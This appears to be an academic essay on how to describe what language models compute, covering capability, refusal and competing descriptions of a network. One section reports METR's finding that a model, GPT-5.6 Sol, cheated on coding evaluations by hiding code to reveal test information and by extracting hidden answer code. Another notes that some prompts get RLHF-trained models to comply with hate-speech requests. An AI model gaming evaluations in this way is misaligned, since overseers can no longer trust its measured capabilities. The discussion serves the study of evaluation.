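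Newer work looks for competence in a network's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes for truth failed on negated sentences, but according to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues later found two directions in that activity. One tracks truth in general and carries over to new topics, while the other also depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. If a readout based on this work marked a statement as false while the model asserted it, we could say the model can recognise the falsehood but fails to act on it. Herrmann and Levinstein would also require evidence that the model uses the distinction to produce its outputs. Friedman and Duede warn that the readout might be tracking something that usually goes with truth, such as what experts widely believe. Testing the readout on popular misconceptions could help distinguish these possibilities. Repeating a misconception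 can also be a good prediction of text and still mislead the user.

### What it takes to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) combine the learned function with a standard taken from the task. They identify a language model with the function its weights compute, and treat the prompt and the routine for picking tokens as background conditions. On their account, a model can do something if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing it.

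They call this direction "trying", without implying that the model has intentions, and propose a behavioural test for it. The output should change when a relevant part of the question changes, and stay the same when only the wording does. If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that has been told to always output 57 also answers the original question correctly, but it fails the test because it would output 57 for 24 + 34 too.

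When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only a number, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled out the word and found the single D. Suppose instead that a single model fails the number-only prompt but succeeds when told to spell the word first. If it also answers 2 for "DEEPSEED", still succeeds when the question is reworded and does as well on other words, then on Harding and Sharadin's account it can count letters, and its failure under the number-only prompt is a failure of performance.

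A model's general ability to count letters may not help customers who only type the bare question. Harding and Sharadin therefore allow narrower claims about what a model can do as deployed, so the same model can have the ability in general but lack it in a particular product.

Their account has difficulty with prompts that contain a complete procedure for a task the model would never otherwise manage. The model could pass the behavioural test by following the procedure. One successful prompt is enough for the general ability, so a skill that the prompt supplied seems to count as the model's own. Restricting the claim to prompts that real users would write helps, but the ability then depends on the users as well as the model.

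The test can also exclude failures that matter. When GPT-4 decoded an unfamiliar cipher as "To be or not to be", its output probably depended little on the coded letters, so the test might not count that output as an attempt at decoding. If evaluators excluded enough such cases, GPT-4 could look like a good decoder. Harding and Sharadin, however, warn against strong claims about models that attempt only a narrow range of questions.

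The same distinction separates refusal from inability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that RLHF usually leaves a model able to write hate speech but makes it try less often, which is why some prompts can still get it to comply. They acknowledge that their account has a problem if training works so well that no prompt could make the model try. We would then want to say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One amendment they consider is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model.

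### One set of runs, three scores

Evaluators face the same choice about what to count when a model cheats. In June, METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results it estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

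METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

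| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

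The weights and the recorded attempts are the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants a problem solved within the rules. Counting it as success makes sense only if the task is to pass the checks by any means, which a reward based on those checks would also reinforce. Excluding the cheating attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's method, because a model that extracts the answer isn't trying to solve the problem, and we learn little about whether it could have. Excluding them left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

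METR believes that the prompts and exact instructions can also influence how often a model cheats. Instructions help determine which strategies are against the rules, so changing the wording could affect both what the model does and how evaluators classify it. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it based this judgment on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

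## Can several computational-level descriptions be true of one network?

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible because METR treated cheating differently in each, so each is an answer to a different question about the same runs. Pluralism is the view that one system can similarly have several correct computational-level descriptions. This is clearly true when the descriptions concern different questions, objects or periods of time, but harder to assess when the physical facts don't determine what a system computes.

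### Different questions, objects and time scales

Descriptions based on the training objective, the learned function and the task can all be true of the same decoded reply, because they cover different things. The training objective explains why the weights favour the reply, the learned function gives its exact probability, and the task provides the standard for judging whether it was useful to the user.

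People who seem to disagree may also be describing different objects. Pretraining lowers the loss, a base model outputs probabilities, the Assistant character tries to help (if the persona account is right), and a deployed system with databases and filters answers customers' questions. Hamrick and Mohamed show how this causes confusion. A critic might complain that the Atari program doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. The critic could be objecting to the program's goal, which is to get a high score, not to discover objects, or to the part that processes images, which may be badly suited to representing separate objects. Changing the goal would address the first objection, and replacing the image-processing part would address the second.

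Davies and Khakzar point out that this earlier work applied Marr's levels to learning, not to the trained network. For the Atari program, Hamrick and Mohamed put the learning algorithm at the middle level and the network's design at the lowest. This helps someone building such a program, but it leaves out what the finished network represents and what procedure it follows. The criticism is less fair to Hamrick and Mohamed's separate analysis of the image-processing part, where the middle level is convolution, an operation the network carries out every time it runs.

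A description can also be true of one period and false of another. The network that learned modular addition was close to a lookup table early in training and an adder by the end, while training pushed it towards a lower loss throughout. In a conversation, a language model's weights stay the same, but the task can change with every message. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI researchers may find the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour useful. Tinbergen asked what triggers a behaviour, how it develops during an animal's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. Answers to all four questions can be true of the same behaviour.

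Researchers still have to decide which description to use. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because researchers usually have to choose where to draw the line between levels and justify that choice. Commonly proposed goals for the top level include modelling how meanings are related in text, reliably following instructions or users' preferences, and doing the specific task requested, such as writing code for a website. The first is close to what pretraining rewards, the second is close to what post-training rewards, and the third is what the user wants.

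Angelou ends with a pragmatist proposal inspired by the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. Pragmatists about computation generally hold that the right description depends on what researchers want to explain. Someone studying a model's mistakes might therefore describe it by its training objective, while someone deciding whether to buy it might describe it by its task.

### A gate that computes AND or OR

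Shagrir uses an electronic gate to argue that a system's physical behaviour may not determine what it computes. The gate has two inputs and one output, and each carries a low voltage (below 5 volts) or a high one (5 to 10 volts). The output is low only when both inputs are low. To treat the gate's behaviour as logic, we have to decide which voltage stands for "true".

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
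|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | True, true: true | False, false: false |
| High | Low | High | True, false: true | False, true: false |
| Low | High | High | False, true: true | True, false: false |
| Low | Low | Low | False, false: false | True, true: true |

A logic gate that outputs a high voltage when at least one input is high, and a low voltage otherwise, computes OR if high means true. If low means true, the same gate computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low.

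Shagrir then connects the gate to a mechanical arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one set-up, high voltages represent pressure and the arm moves if either sensor detects it, so OR explains the arm's movement. In another, low voltages represent pressure and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it, so AND explains the movement. Since the gate is the same in both, Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

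In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the two arms differ only causally, in the voltages that reach the gate. She thinks that specifying how the gate behaves under each voltage fully specifies its computation. But the voltages in the table are the same in both set-ups, so they don't determine whether to call the gate OR or AND. This is awkward for Egan because she takes the mathematical function to be the core of a computational theory.

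Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, avoids the difficulty by denying that the logical function is part of the computation. The voltages distinguish this gate from its mirror image, whose output is high only when both inputs are high, and he thinks nothing more is needed. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, and so would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical systems ever compute the same thing.

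Making the circuit bigger doesn't usually remove the ambiguity. Some functions avoid it because swapping true and false everywhere leaves them unchanged. NOT is an example, since it turns each value into the other whichever way we label them. But Fresco and colleagues show that such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Of the 2^(2^*n*) possible logical functions of *n* inputs, only 2^(2^(*n*−1)) are unchanged by the swap. That is 4 out of 16 for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five. A neuroscientist who claims that a brain circuit computes AND therefore has to look outside the circuit, perhaps to neighbouring cells, for a reason to prefer AND to OR.

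### Do fixed tokens remove the problem?

There is usually no real doubt about which function a language model computes, because anyone who runs the model uses the vocabulary file that came with it. The learned function is a mapping between tokens, not between voltages, and the file gives every token a number. The file is separate from the weights, so if someone swapped its entries for "true" and "false", the same arithmetic would give a different mapping between texts.

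The file determines which tokens the model outputs, but not what a user takes them to stand for. Suppose a model completes pairs of digits by giving 0 for "0, 0" and 1 for every other pair. An engineer who writes 1 for a triggered alarm can use it to check whether either of two alarms has gone off. Another engineer, who writes 0 for a triggered alarm, can use it to check whether both have. The model computes the same thing for both engineers, and only their tasks differ, unless they explain their conventions in the prompt. In that case, the model receives different inputs and might respond differently.

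Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate this problem of interpretation from the problem of how to group a system's states. They imagine a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is 7–10 volts if exactly one input is in that range, 0–3 volts if both inputs are 0–3 volts, and 4–6 volts in every other case. If only 7–10 volts counts as true, the gate computes exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one input is true. If 4–6 volts also counts as true, the gate computes ordinary OR.

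Even when the tokens are fixed, outputs can be grouped in different ways. For the task, "Stay here!" and "It says to stay here" are the same answer, like the two French translations of "The meeting is cancelled", but the training objective scores them separately. The two groupings are compatible. If we know the learned function and the routine for picking tokens, we can work out how often the model gives an acceptable answer. We can't work out the function from that success rate, because many different functions would give the same rate.

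Some differences of interpretation don't matter. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe an adder that we can also treat as a multiplier, by reading each number *x* as 2 to the power *x*. The sum 2 + 3 = 5 then becomes 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules work similarly, as does software that finds the probability of a whole text by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Nobody needs to decide whether such software "really" adds or multiplies, since both descriptions lead us to expect the same results.

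The problem is more serious inside the network, where no vocabulary file labels the activity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every possible explanation of a given kind (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, 2025). One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed exclusive OR perfectly. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms on it, and each got a perfect score on a standard causal test in several places in the network.

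This ambiguity is at Marr's middle level, since the network computes exclusive OR whichever algorithm we attribute to it. But it also affects arguments about the computational level that rely on evidence from inside the network. If researchers find a state that behaves like a representation of a task or a character, another interpretation of the same activity may fit equally well, and in a large network nobody can check all the alternatives.

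### The case for one privileged description

If several descriptions can be true, we might worry that any description will do. Coelho Mollo's *Against Computational Perspectivalism* considers the view that what a system computes depends on an observer's perspective. Someone could regard a lamp as computing the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, just to illustrate a point. If one person's interest were enough to settle what a system computes, we could say that any system was computing one function correctly and, just as fairly, that it was computing countless others incorrectly, which would make the idea of an error useless.

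Coelho Mollo proposes instead that a physical system computes only if computing is part of what it is supposed to do, which doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. Natural selection, learning, or the system's contribution to an organism's goals can determine what it is supposed to do. Suppose a fault makes a computer display "s" whenever someone presses the "a" key. As Kripke argued about machines in general, the physical workings alone don't show that this is a mistake.

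This is a good argument that some descriptions are better than others, but it doesn't clearly single out one description of a language model, because pretraining and post-training selected for different things. Coelho Mollo also allows that the functions of artefacts may partly depend on what their designers and users intend. A theory meant to give one answer could therefore give an assistant several functions, and these might conflict, for example when the most probable reply is false.

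Another option is to choose the most detailed description, which for the three-range gate keeps all three ranges separate. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo both think this description fixes what the gate computes. The counterpart for a language model is the learned function. One reason to choose it is that the other descriptions must match it on any outputs they cover. But the learned function alone doesn't determine which outputs are mistakes, and Coelho Mollo insists that a theory of computation must allow for mistakes. He has to get the standard of error from what the system is supposed to do, so even on his view the most detailed description is not enough.

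Others accept many descriptions. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that David Chalmers thinks some systems perform more than one computation at once and isn't troubled by this. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if every physical system implemented every computational model, saying that a system computes something need not be trivial, because such claims are relative to a context. But a context can serve as little purpose as calling a lamp a computer. Coelho Mollo ultimately rejects perspectivalism, but agrees that it can avoid triviality if the perspective belongs to a whole science with demanding standards. The standards he considers include requiring a description to add to our knowledge and to help us control the system.

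### Tests for a description

Three tests would exclude the lamp and still leave room for more than one description of a language model:

- The description should help us predict behaviour that we have not yet observed.
- It should separate success from error.
- It should tell us what would have been different if the objective, the weights or the use had been different.

Prediction matters most, because almost any description can be fitted to old results. The test of success and error reflects Coelho Mollo's point about the faulty keyboard. He and his colleagues list what a computational-level account of deception by an AI system would need, including a statement of what would count as success or failure. They note that most research has started with the lower levels instead.

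The test about differences comes from work on causal explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) holds that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and shows how to check this for an algorithm. Suppose someone claims that a network compares its first two inputs, compares its last two, and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. We can run the network on one set of inputs and replace the activity that supposedly records the first comparison with activity from a case where that comparison came out differently. If the claim is right, the output should change as the algorithm requires. At the computational level, we would change the training text, the weights or the request instead.

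Saying that the lamp computes the identity function fails these tests. It doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing about the switch, and if the bulb burns out, we don't need the identity function to see that something has gone wrong.

### One cipher request, four descriptions

The tests give different results for the four descriptions of a model that someone has asked to decode a message.

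| Computational level | What to expect with new messages | What counts as an error | What would change the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | More mistakes on rare shifts and odd sentences, often towards familiar phrases | A low probability for the words that usually follow such a request | Different training text, such as text full of botched solutions |
| Learned function | Exact probabilities, but only after running the model | Nothing | Different weights |
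| Task | The right answer for every shift and every sentence | Any reply that doesn't give the decoded message | A different request, such as one to encode a message |
| Simulator | Replies that depend on who seems to be writing | A reply that doesn't fit the character | Earlier text that suggests a careless solver |

These descriptions are compatible when the model replies "Stay here!". Méloux and colleagues say two explanations conflict only if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way but attribute different computations to the system. Explaining how the weights came to favour "Stay here!" is a different aim from judging whether the reply is correct.

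The descriptions conflict when we use them to predict the same thing and they give different predictions. Suppose we want to predict how well a model will decode an odd sentence in a cipher that shifts each letter by nine places. If the model simply performs the task, it should do as well as it does with an ordinary sentence and a shift of thirteen. If its training on text limits what it can do, it should do worse, and GPT-4 did much worse. If a newer model decoded everything equally well, the task would be the better basis for predicting its behaviour. In either case, we can still use the task to judge whether the model succeeds.

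The learned function can't give a wrong prediction of the model's behavior, because anyone who wants a prediction from it has to run the model and see what happens. A summary of the function, such as "It can decode shifts of one, three and thirteen but no others", would be a useful description of a model, but a single test with a shift of five could refute it.

We could compare the task view with the simulator view by putting the same coded message into two documents, such as the answer page of a puzzle book and a story about a boy who always gets ciphers wrong. If a base model's task is to decode the message in both documents, it should give the right answer both times. On the simulator view, it should give the right answer in the puzzle book and usually a wrong one in the story.

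That experiment would not distinguish the simulator view from the training objective, since a good predictor of text would also predict that the boy fails. Only the simulator view requires the network to keep track of who is writing. Researchers would have to look for this tracking in the network's internal activity, where the evidence could be ambiguous in the way Méloux and colleagues found.

Reinforcement learning could make the objective and the simulator view lead to different predictions about outputs as well. Suppose developers rewarded a model for correctly decoding thousands of messages, none of them in stories. The model might then decode the boy's message correctly, even though this spoiled the story. Someone who knew about the rewards could have predicted this from the strengthened habit of decoding, while someone who relied on the character would have expected a mistake.
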